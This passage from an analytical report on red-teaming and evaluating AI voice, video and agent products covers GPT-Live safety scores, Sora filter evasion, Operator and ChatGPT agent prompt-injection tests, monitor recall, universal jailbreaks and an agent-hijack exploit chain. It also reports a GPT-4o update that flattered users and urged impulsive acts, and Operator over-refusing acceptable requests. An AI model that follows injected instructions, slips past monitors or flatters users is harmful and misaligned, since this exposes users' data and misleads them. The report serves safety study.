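| Hate | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | not tested | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | not tested | 0.80 → 0.96 |

Every score improved on the synthetic prompts. Of the twelve comparisons on real audio, six scores rose, four stayed the same and two fell.

Across the six categories in both tests, GPT-Live-1 averaged 0.94 on synthetic prompts and 0.93 on real audio. This was a gain over Advanced Voice Mode of about 22 points on synthetic prompts but only 4 on real audio, because Advanced Voice Mode averaged 0.72 on the synthetic prompts and 0.89 on the real audio.

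The starting score is low partly because of how OpenAI chose the prompts. It built the real-audio test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic prompts even more closely at its existing models' likely weaknesses. This kind of selection favours a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures overlap only by chance. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score zero and the new one about 90%, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection was much less extreme, but it probably accounts for some of the improvement.

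### Why emotional reliance was different

Gains on real recordings were large in at least one category, illicit behaviour, where GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.74 to 0.97. A request for help with a crime is often recognisable from a sentence or two, whether a user or a program wrote it.

Emotional reliance is harder to recognise. In a synthetic prompt, a user might say they no longer need any friends except ChatGPT, while a real user might ask the model to stay on the line until they fall asleep, as they have every night that month. No single sentence in that conversation is alarming, but a kind reply could still deepen the dependence. OpenAI notes that its real recordings are often more ambiguous than its synthetic prompts, and warns that good results on those prompts may not carry over to real use.

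GPT-Live's more natural conversation might also contribute. OpenAI found that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in head-to-head comparisons, and a model that is better company may more easily encourage people to depend on it. This is speculation, and the safety test graded only the model's replies, not whether users became attached.

OpenAI describes the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 as slight and not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two models are equally safe. If each model had answered 100 conversations, one would have failed 12 and the other 18. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 4. The same fall would be significant with about 270 conversations per model, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number it used.

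The fall should also be taken seriously because the prompts were selected around the old model's weaknesses, which should have made the new model look better. OpenAI reports that later rounds of red teaming found its fixes robust, including those for emotional reliance, but the real-audio result makes that less convincing for emotional reliance.

It is also unclear whether the model received the original audio from the real recordings. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then graded it. If the model received only the transcripts, the test preserved what users said but lost their tone and background noise. OpenAI states explicitly that it played the synthetic prompts as audio, so the test based on real recordings may have included less sound than the synthetic one.

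### The October update

OpenAI replaced GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1 in October 2026 and published a system card for the new version. According to the Belarusian technology site kv.by, the new models generally matched their predecessors on safety but did worse in four areas: mental health, emotional reliance, cruelty, and what the site calls "content of a delicate nature". The last two probably correspond to OpenAI's categories for gore and sexual content. kv.by doesn't give scores or specify whether the declines were on real or synthetic audio.

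Emotional reliance was a problem in two successive releases. This makes chance a somewhat less plausible explanation for the July result, but it is weak evidence without the figures. The new model could fall several points below GPT-Live-1's synthetic scores and still be well ahead of Advanced Voice Mode.

The update had mixed effects on honesty too. The main model admitted problems in programming tasks more often than its predecessor, while the smaller model, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, did so slightly less often. When OpenAI switched off internet access, the smaller model improved and the main one got worse. kv.by also reports that at least some of the tests ran without the public product's safeguards, so users might not see the same declines.

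Repeated tests are good at catching this kind of regression. A tester who found GPT-Live-1.1 pleasant to talk to could easily miss an increase from, say, 10 bad replies in 100 to 14. The company still has to decide how to respond to the result. OpenAI released the update and said it would look into the causes and try to improve the scores in later versions.

### Where people are still needed

Automatic tests can do much of the checking for known faults. This saves money and spares people from reading or hearing the same disturbing material for every release. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm, and recommend using automation so that testers can spend their time where it is most valuable.

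In a fixed conversation, however, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model would have said, whereas a human tester can notice a hesitant refusal and press harder. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI used very long conversations that deliberately included bad replies from earlier models. This is a demanding test of whether the new model can recover from a bad start, but the new model might never have made those mistakes.

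OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an update to two of its models, includes mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. A simulated user can adapt each message to the model's last one, and can do so thousands of times, but it still depends on its designers' idea of how a distressed or manipulative person behaves.

Scale AI used programs first and then people, a different order from OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3. One program proposed ways to make a voice model fail, and another tried them in synthetic speech. When an attack worked, the first program summarised the tactic for human contributors, who recorded spontaneous conversations until the model failed. The resulting benchmark has 452 conversations from 47 speakers, including hesitations, corrections and room noise. Scale AI reports that the human recordings exposed errors that synthetic data alone would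 have missed.

Developers also need people to find faults that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures, then restored limited access after improving the model's training and monitoring.

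A test built from real speech can still miss unusual faults. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 voice models by occasionally giving people two answers during their everyday conversations. Early in a conversation, people rejected answers mostly because the model had misunderstood the audio. From the eleventh turn onwards, the content of the answers became a more common reason. A test made only of short conversations could therefore miss many of the later problems.

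Gosai and colleagues also excluded utterances shorter than five seconds and filler such as "okay". This makes sense for comparing answer quality, since few people strongly prefer one reply to "okay" over another. But the same rule would have removed most of the short, often inaudible messages that OpenAI linked to GPT-4o's imitation of its users.

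## How later voice, video and computer-using models were staged

OpenAI saved the consumer app for the last phase of GPT-4o testing, when the model was almost finished, but it didn't make this order standard. Outside testers of Sora, its video generator, used the product for about three months before launch. Operator and ChatGPT agent browse websites and act on them for the user, so their testers needed a product connected to the web. GPT-Live, the voice model that replaced Advanced Voice Mode, went through three rounds of red teaming without any filters. Amazon also brought in outside testers for Nova, a family of models that handle text, images and video, but it published less about the conditions they worked under.

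| Campaign | Testers | When | Version and safeguards | Interface | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, phase 4 | 65 external testers | Ended June 2024 | Final candidates, with the app's safeguards | iOS app | Not reported by phase |
| Sora | External testers in nine countries | September to December 2024 | Successive versions, with changing safeguards | Sora product | New safeguards, stricter filters, longer blocklists |
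| Operator, first stage | OpenAI staff | Before January 2025 | No safeguards | Not reported | Initial safeguards |
| Operator, second stage | External testers in 20 countries | Before January 2025 | Initial safeguards | Operator itself | More safeguards, better detection of attacks |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 16 external specialists | Before July 2025 | Safety training and early filters | Pre-release web interface | Patches to filters and product |
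| ChatGPT agent, government testing | British and American institutes | Before July 2025; the Americans also after release | An older model first, then prototypes | Prototypes, then the released product | Patches for seven attacks found by the British |
| GPT-Live | Internal and external testers | Three rounds before July 2026 | No safety training at first; no filters in any round | Not reported | Training aimed at the weakest areas |
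| Amazon Nova | Three companies and a university group | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Unspecified changes during development |

### Sora: three months in the product

According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the first tests of Sora took place in early 2024, on a model without the product's safeguards. From September until the December launch, external testers used the product while OpenAI kept changing its safeguards. They tested more than 15,000 generations.

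Starting with the product so early made sense because much of what a Sora user can do depends on its tools. Users can upload a picture or video, extend it, change parts of it, or blend two clips. The testers found that repeatedly editing a clip the filters had accepted could lead to forbidden content that no single prompt would have produced, and that harmless uploads could become sexual, violent or deceptive videos. Testers with only a prompt box and the bare model could not have discovered either weakness. Both resemble the gradual drift that happens in long conversations, with the user building on a clip instead of an earlier reply.

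Other findings depended less on the editing tools. Some fictional and medical contexts weakened the protection against sexual content until OpenAI added safeguards. After enough attempts, testers also learned which words triggered the filters and rephrased their requests without those words. OpenAI used the results to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, and applied stricter moderation to uploads that included people.

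The value of the 15,000 generations depends on how testers divided them among versions of the model, which OpenAI doesn't report. If testers made all of them with one version and never saw a particular fault, that fault's rate on similar prompts would probably be below one in 5,000. If they split them evenly among ten versions, the final version would have had only 1,500, and the same reasoning would give a limit of one in 500.

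Another group of outsiders, more than 300 artists and other early users in over 60 countries, made more than 500,000 requests to Sora over nine months, about 33 for every generation the red teamers tested. They were trying to get work done, so they noticed different problems. Some found the visible watermark got in their way, and OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it while keeping hidden data about the video's origin. OpenAI also learned that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT. Red teamers are less likely to report that filters are too strict, because their job is to break them.

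OpenAI then built tests from the early users' requests, the red teamers' attacks and synthetic prompts written by GPT-4. This gave it examples of ordinary as well as hostile use before launch, which it had lacked for GPT-4o's voice mode.

Video generation also leaves more time for checks than live speech does. A clip takes at least a few seconds to generate, so Sora can run slower, more precise checks without making the user wait noticeably longer.

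OpenAI still limited Sora to adults at launch and restricted uploads showing people's faces. It also released Sora 2 in stages, starting with a limited number of invitations, according to the *Sora 2* system card.

### Operator: tests with real consequences

Operator was a research preview, an early product for a limited group of users. Its model processed screenshots of a web browser and used a cursor and keyboard to carry out tasks such as buying groceries. Full product access therefore meant access to real shops and email accounts. Unlike a bad answer from a voice model, an agent's mistake may involve an action, such as sending an email, that a tester can't undo by closing the app.

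OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a different testing order from GPT-4o's. Staff from the company's safety, security and product teams first tested a model without safeguards, and had instructions to step in before it could do any real harm. OpenAI then added initial safeguards and gave external testers access to Operator. OpenAI doesn't explain why external testers had to wait, but an agent without safeguards and with an internet connection could hurt people who had never agreed to be part of a test, and a company can supervise its own staff more closely.

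The external testers spoke two dozen languages between them. OpenAI thanks 48 individuals and two organisations, so the group was probably smaller than the one in GPT-4o's last phase. OpenAI asked the testers to get around the safeguards but advised them not to request anything that could cause real harm. Some created mock websites, databases or emails to show that an attack would work.

This limits how realistic agent testing can be. A tester can use a fake bank page to see whether Operator enters the user's account number, but not to find out whether the real bank would have noticed the fraud and stopped the payment. OpenAI acknowledges that the findings may not capture the worst real-world risks, and gives this as a reason for starting with a small group of users.

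Operator could also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and the model made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these worse mistakes could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

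OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask the user before it did anything with lasting effects, such as completing a purchase. OpenAI estimated that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Confirmation works only if the user reads the question, so it depends on the product as much as on the model. Someone ordering the week's shopping may approve the tenth request without reading it, and a test that only counts how often the model asks would miss this.

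The safeguards also made Operator refuse more acceptable requests. On OpenAI's standard test of such requests, it avoided over-refusal only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

### Hidden instructions on a web page

The external testers also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model will read. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. Prompt injection also affects ordinary chatbots, but an agent with access to someone's email can do much more damage.

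OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against some earlier version. The attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios without safeguards, 47% with only warnings added to the model's instructions, and 23% against the final version. A manual review of the remaining successful attacks found one truly worrying case, which a separate monitor caught.

That monitor watches the screen and pauses Operator when it suspects an injection. Its recall was 99% on 77 attempts drawn from red-teaming sessions. During one session, testers found new attacks that revealed a recall of only 79%, which OpenAI raised to 99% within a day. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its performance on unfamiliar attacks, since OpenAI had updated the monitor in response to the testers' discoveries. The quick repair is also a good reason to have testers and engineers work at the same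 time.

The monitor raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. That rate is low for a single screen, but a long task may involve many screens. If false alarms were independent, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause.

Four months after launch, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, and kept the same layered approach to safety. The API version stayed on the older model. The January tests predated this change, so they covered a partly different product.

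### ChatGPT agent: several tests for several questions

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with OpenAI's research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports human red teaming in two areas, biological risk and prompt injection. The testing was much narrower than GPT-4o's but went deeper, partly because OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat the agent as potentially able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

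For the biological tests, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced members of its Red Teaming Network who had relevant doctorates. They worked in a pre-release version of the product's web interface, with safety training and early filters in place, and every conversation involved tools such as web browsing. They followed a rubric that listed the dangerous information to look for.

The specialists submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth a closer look, including 25 over-refusals. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI either patched the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content, but it doesn't give the number for each, so it is unclear whether the specialists mainly found gaps in the safeguards or disagreements about the rules.

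OpenAI used the same pre-release interface to test whether the agent would help people without training in biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to it, then took two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

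OpenAI reasonably concluded that the agent had no large effect, but it had designed the study to detect only large effects. On the first quiz, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15, so a moderate benefit remains possible. A written quiz also does not test the laboratory work that a real attempt would require.

The UK's AI Security Institute started much earlier, testing o3 with an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, it found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI later reproduced all seven in early versions of ChatGPT agent, which had a different model and more tools, and patched them.

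The institute also had information that no customer would have, including the text of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the monitor that checks biological content. This made the test less realistic but probably better at finding weaknesses, because the testers could read why the monitor had blocked a request, while a real attacker would have to guess.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent and found three weaknesses that each let it get past some of the safeguards but not all. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine much of the protection.

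### Flaws that needed the whole agent

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped it understand how the system's parts fitted together, and then tested the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws that it at first thought an attacker couldn't use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

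This is stronger evidence for product testing than anything published about GPT-4o's fourth phase. The danger came from the two software flaws in combination with the model. A conventional security review might have dismissed the flaws, as CAISI itself nearly did, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

The agent campaign also tested account enforcement, which ordinary red teaming usually has to leave out. For two days, OpenAI sent the testers' traffic to the system that enforces its account rules. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned all the accounts. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the product intensively, but the test didn't measure whether it would detect someone who asked one suspicious question a week, or how often it would flag a biologist doing legitimate work.

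For prompt injection, OpenAI brought in several cybersecurity organisations to work alongside its own staff. It withheld details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers, but published scores for the model tested without the product's other protections. In a browser that reads pages as text, the model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions that OpenAI had generated synthetically. In the visual browser, it ignored 95% of those based on red teamers' scenarios, but resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it to someone else. The o3 version of Operator, an older product with fewer tools, had resisted 75% of the same kind of attack. The newer product's monitors and confirmations were therefore more important.

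### GPT-Live: three rounds without filters

OpenAI ran three rounds of red teaming on GPT-Live as the model's safety training progressed. In the first round, internal and external testers working in several languages tried a model with no safety training to find out what it would do by default. None of the rounds included system-level safeguards, such as the live checks that can interrupt a reply or end a call.

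The testers examined risks specific to voice, including impersonation, identifying speakers, requests in a childlike voice, and audio disturbances. They also looked at self-harm, scams and emotional reliance. The first round helped OpenAI decide to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already followed the rules on voice cloning.

This design is in one respect easier to interpret than GPT-4o's four phases. The third round adds no new filter, so if testers succeed less often, the improvement probably comes from the training, provided that the testers and their methods stayed much the same. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but it gives no success rates, so outsiders can't compare the rounds.

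The design also prevented the GPT-Live red teamers from finding errors in the live checks, such as a filter ending a call because it misclassified the plot of a violent film as a threat. OpenAI may have tested these checks separately, but its system card describes no human red teaming through the app.

The app existed in time for such a test. Willison (2026), the software developer who had tried GPT-4o's live video, wrote on launch day that he had used GPT-Live on his iPhone for a few weeks. His preview access wasn't described as red teaming, and he may have had no duty to look for harm or report what he found. Still, his access shows that OpenAI was willing and able to let outsiders use the unreleased model on their phones.

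Even a thorough test of the app would not have covered other products built on the model. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 through its API on 10 September, two months after launching it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, the API version supports telephone calls and custom voices. A company can build a phone agent that sounds and behaves very differently from ChatGPT, so "the full consumer product" may mean hundreds of products, most of which OpenAI doesn't run.

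### Amazon Nova: known testers, unknown conditions

Amazon faces a similar difficulty with Nova, which it offers to developers through its cloud service Bedrock. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Amazon (2025) names its outside testers and describes their methods in some detail, but doesn't give the interface they used, the dates or the model versions. It also doesn't report whether the testers had to get past Nova's filters for prompts and answers.

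ActiveFence, a company that combats harmful online content, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Deloitte asked 30 biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon, then followed up where the first answers seemed worrying. A group at Carnegie Mellon University tested the models' knowledge of chemicals. One of its tests used 1,810 prompts, five for each of 362 common chemicals.

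Another company, Nemesys Insights, split eight experts into two teams and had them spend six hours planning attacks with radioactive or nuclear material in two scenarios. This exercise comes closest to realistic use because a team has to pursue a goal instead of answering isolated questions. Much of the other work resembles a capability evaluation more than an attack on a product, and could have been done through an API alone.

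Amazon's own testers addressed multimodal risks directly. They developed more than 300 attack techniques, some of which hid harmful material in innocent-looking pictures, and tried them alone and in combination. A program then generated variations on prompts that people had identified as potentially harmful, and used the successful ones to produce the next batch.

Amazon used the outside testers' findings to improve the models during development. This suggests that the testers saw more than one version, but it isn't enough to reconstruct any stages. It's also unclear what a final product stage would have looked like, because a bank and a toy company might build very different apps on the same Nova model. Each app would need its own test, as Microsoft recognised when it tested Bing Chat after testing the underlying GPT-4 model.

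### Has human testing moved away from the product?

In 2024, 65 people talked to GPT-4o through the app before its public release. Two years later, OpenAI's account of red teaming for GPT-4o's replacement doesn't mention anyone testing it through the app. Automated tests and monitoring may have taken over this work, or people may still test finished products while companies publish less about it.

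OpenAI's automated attackers have improved considerably since 2024. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to defend themselves. It practised in simulated settings that included web browsing, email and calendars, and OpenAI used it to strengthen GPT-5.6. The company's researchers say it came up with new kinds of prompt injection. One OpenAI researcher told the magazine that the risks grow as agents take on more tasks, and that human teams alone struggle to keep up with the possible attacks.

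But GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection, where success is fairly easy to define, such as whether the agent sent a confidential file. Tone of voice and emotional attachment are harder to score. The case for replacing human testers is therefore much stronger for agents than for voice. Oddly, the clearest examples of people testing the product come from the agent campaigns.

Monitoring has also grown. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.1 system card that measurements from live use can show how common a risk is and whether people's behavior is changing, while its offline tests focus on something closer to the worst case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: isolated research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before each move, and OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. The stages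 are defined by who uses the model, and none is specifically for outside red teamers.

Monitoring can find faults that no team of testers would. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate. A fault that affects one in a million of them each week would reach about 150 people, but a group of 65 testers would almost certainly never see it. However, those 150 people encounter the fault before the company acts on it, and monitoring has to detect it first. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the harm is serious or when nobody has thought to look for it.

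There is also good evidence that people still test products. CAISI attacked the released ChatGPT agent, and in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public scheme that pays for reports of safety faults in its products. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) lists browser agents among the targets. To qualify, an agent hijack must be repeatable at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks don't count, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular dangers, such as biological content.

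A bounty attracts many more people than a company could recruit, and they attack the product that customers use. But most of this work starts after release, and payment favours faults that are dramatic and easy to reproduce. OpenAI requires that an attack that hijacks an agent work at least half the time, and GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices would have been too rare to meet that standard.

Red teaming reports have become less detailed in at least some cases. OpenAI published the number of testers, the inputs and the interface for each GPT-4o phase, but only one paragraph about the GPT-Live red teaming. HotHardware's coverage of GPT-Live left out even more, mentioning only internal red teaming although outsiders also took part. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had a security reason to withhold details of the injection attacks, but the number of testers and the interface they used would help an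 attacker very little.

Companies' published scores can also make product testing look rarer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards. These are choices about which scores to publish, and people may have tested the same products in other ways.

The claim that human product testing has disappeared is wrong for computer-using agents but more plausible for voice models. OpenAI specified that GPT-Live's red teamers worked without system-level safeguards, so any testing in the app would have to be a separate exercise that the company left out of its safety report. That is possible, but a company has little reason to omit a test that would reassure people. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, so it can't establish an industry trend.

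Outsiders may also be getting deeper access to models but less access to products. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, their researchers can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The GPT-4o red teamers did not have this kind of access. It should help the four organisations investigate whether a model secretly works against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice, but it won't tell them much about how the finished voice app responds to sounds such as coughing.

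## Failures that appeared after release

External testing of GPT-4o ended in June 2024. Ten months later, a serious fault reached the public in an update that hadn't existed during that testing. Other problems depend on weeks of use or on the habits of a few unusual users, so testers can miss them even with the finished app.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when honest advice would have served them better. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

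OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The fault came from training. In the last part of post-training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

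Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests on the combined model, which use fixed sets of questions. The results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got it seemed to like it.

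That result was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to get good ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good.

The best warning came from OpenAI's own experts, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted two sets of favourable numbers over these vague objections, and later called this the wrong decision.

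The post-mortem's account of the update mentions no outside testers. OpenAI uses external red teamers for its most advanced models and for risky new product features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, so the staged testing of 2024 covered only the start of its time in public use.

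Still, the episode is weak evidence that testing before release can't find sycophancy. The behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, and its experts had sensed something was wrong after ordinary conversations. A tester told to look for flattery would probably have found it in an afternoon. However, OpenAI also saw cases in which memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next, made the sycophancy worse. A tester with a new account would have missed these cases because the model would have had no memories to use.

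OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to run an "alpha" phase with volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The first promise is hard to verify, because a company can treat a fault as grounds for stopping a launch and still decide that a particular case is too mild to stop it. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 in October 2026 although its scores for emotional reliance had fallen, and outsiders can't tell whether the company was following the new policy.

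### What weeks of use can show

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Testers of GPT-4o had already seen users speak to the model as if they were attached to it, but finding out whether such feelings grow takes a longer study.

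*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and analysed the results for 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

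In the October 2025 revision, neither the way of talking nor the topic had a significant effect on the main outcomes, which included loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, regardless of their group.

The second result could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier or that lonely people talk to ChatGPT more, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk beyond the minimum. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the trial also had no comparison group without the chatbot, a limit Fang and colleagues acknowledge, so changes over the month may have followed trends in the wider population. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that an expressive voice makes people dependent, but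 it can't rule out harm from ChatGPT in general.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same trial and reports that 2,539 people enrolled. The researchers excluded many of them for missing daily tasks or surveys, or for using the chatbot too little. The 39% who remained were unusually diligent, and people who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have left early.

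Shi and colleagues looked at a different outcome, whom people would want to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose an AI, a human, both or neither:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

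The shift towards AI happened almost entirely among people whose conversations could become personal. This comparison is stronger than the one based on heavy use because the researchers chose the topics. But the personal group started out 11 points keener on AI than the impersonal group. With about 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large, so the exclusions may have made the groups unequal. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, which deals with part of the problem. They measured people's stated preferences, not whom they actually turned to.

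Some of this shift can begin within minutes. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues had 944 people discuss an emotional experience by text for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. A short session can therefore show a change in preference, but not whether it lasts.

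In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to separate first impressions from the effects of repeated use. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a pattern in the network's internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and encouraging a relationship with the user. In Britain, 2,028 adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

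In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. People also came to feel less understood by the model. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

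Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The decline in appeal means that a tester who compared a warm model with a cold one in a single session, or in an A/B test lasting a few days, would overestimate how much users would like the warm one a month later.

Both trials can also miss harm that is concentrated in a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, a trial with 981 participants would include about one such person on average and would have a 37% chance of including none,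 and in either case the average score would barely change.

### Live traffic and worst cases

Developers can look for rare harms in live traffic, which includes far more conversations than offline tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both offline scores from deliberately hard conversations and early online measurements, which estimate how often bad replies occur in real use. OpenAI took the online measurements during A/B tests before the full launch.

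This table compares each GPT-5.1 model with the version it replaced. Higher offline scores are safer:

| | Offline score | Online result | Confidence in online result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health, Thinking | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 0.986 → 0.945 | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 0.812 → 0.785 | Better | High |

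The two methods give conflicting results on emotional reliance in the Thinking model, and the online result is the only one in the table with high statistical confidence. OpenAI doesn't explain the conflict. The offline decline is small and could be due to chance, but both results could also be right.

For example, suppose that 10,000 real conversations touch on emotional reliance, and only 100 of them are as hard as the offline test. The old model fails in 18.8% of the hard ones, as it did offline, and the new model fails in 21.5%. If the new model also cuts failures in the other 9,900 from 2% to 1%, total failures fall from about 217 to about 120. The typical user is better off, but people in the hardest conversations are slightly worse off.

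The online figure alone would hide the decline in the hard cases, which may include the users at greatest risk, while the offline score alone would make a model that helps most people look worse than its predecessor. The GPT-Live tests built from users' recordings fall between the two, because the speech was real but OpenAI had selected difficult cases.

Online measurement needs a lot of data. OpenAI warns that bad replies in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and that its A/B tests are relatively small, so most of the estimates have wide margins of error. If the old model gave a bad reply in one conversation in 10,000 and the new model halved that rate, OpenAI would need about 470,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

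OpenAI therefore keeps measuring after launch, when it has more data, and can respond by sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. But it can detect only the problems it has chosen to measure. The April 2025 A/B test of ChatGPT had plenty of live traffic, but OpenAI admits its measures weren't detailed enough to reveal sycophancy.

### Sora 2 and the people in the videos

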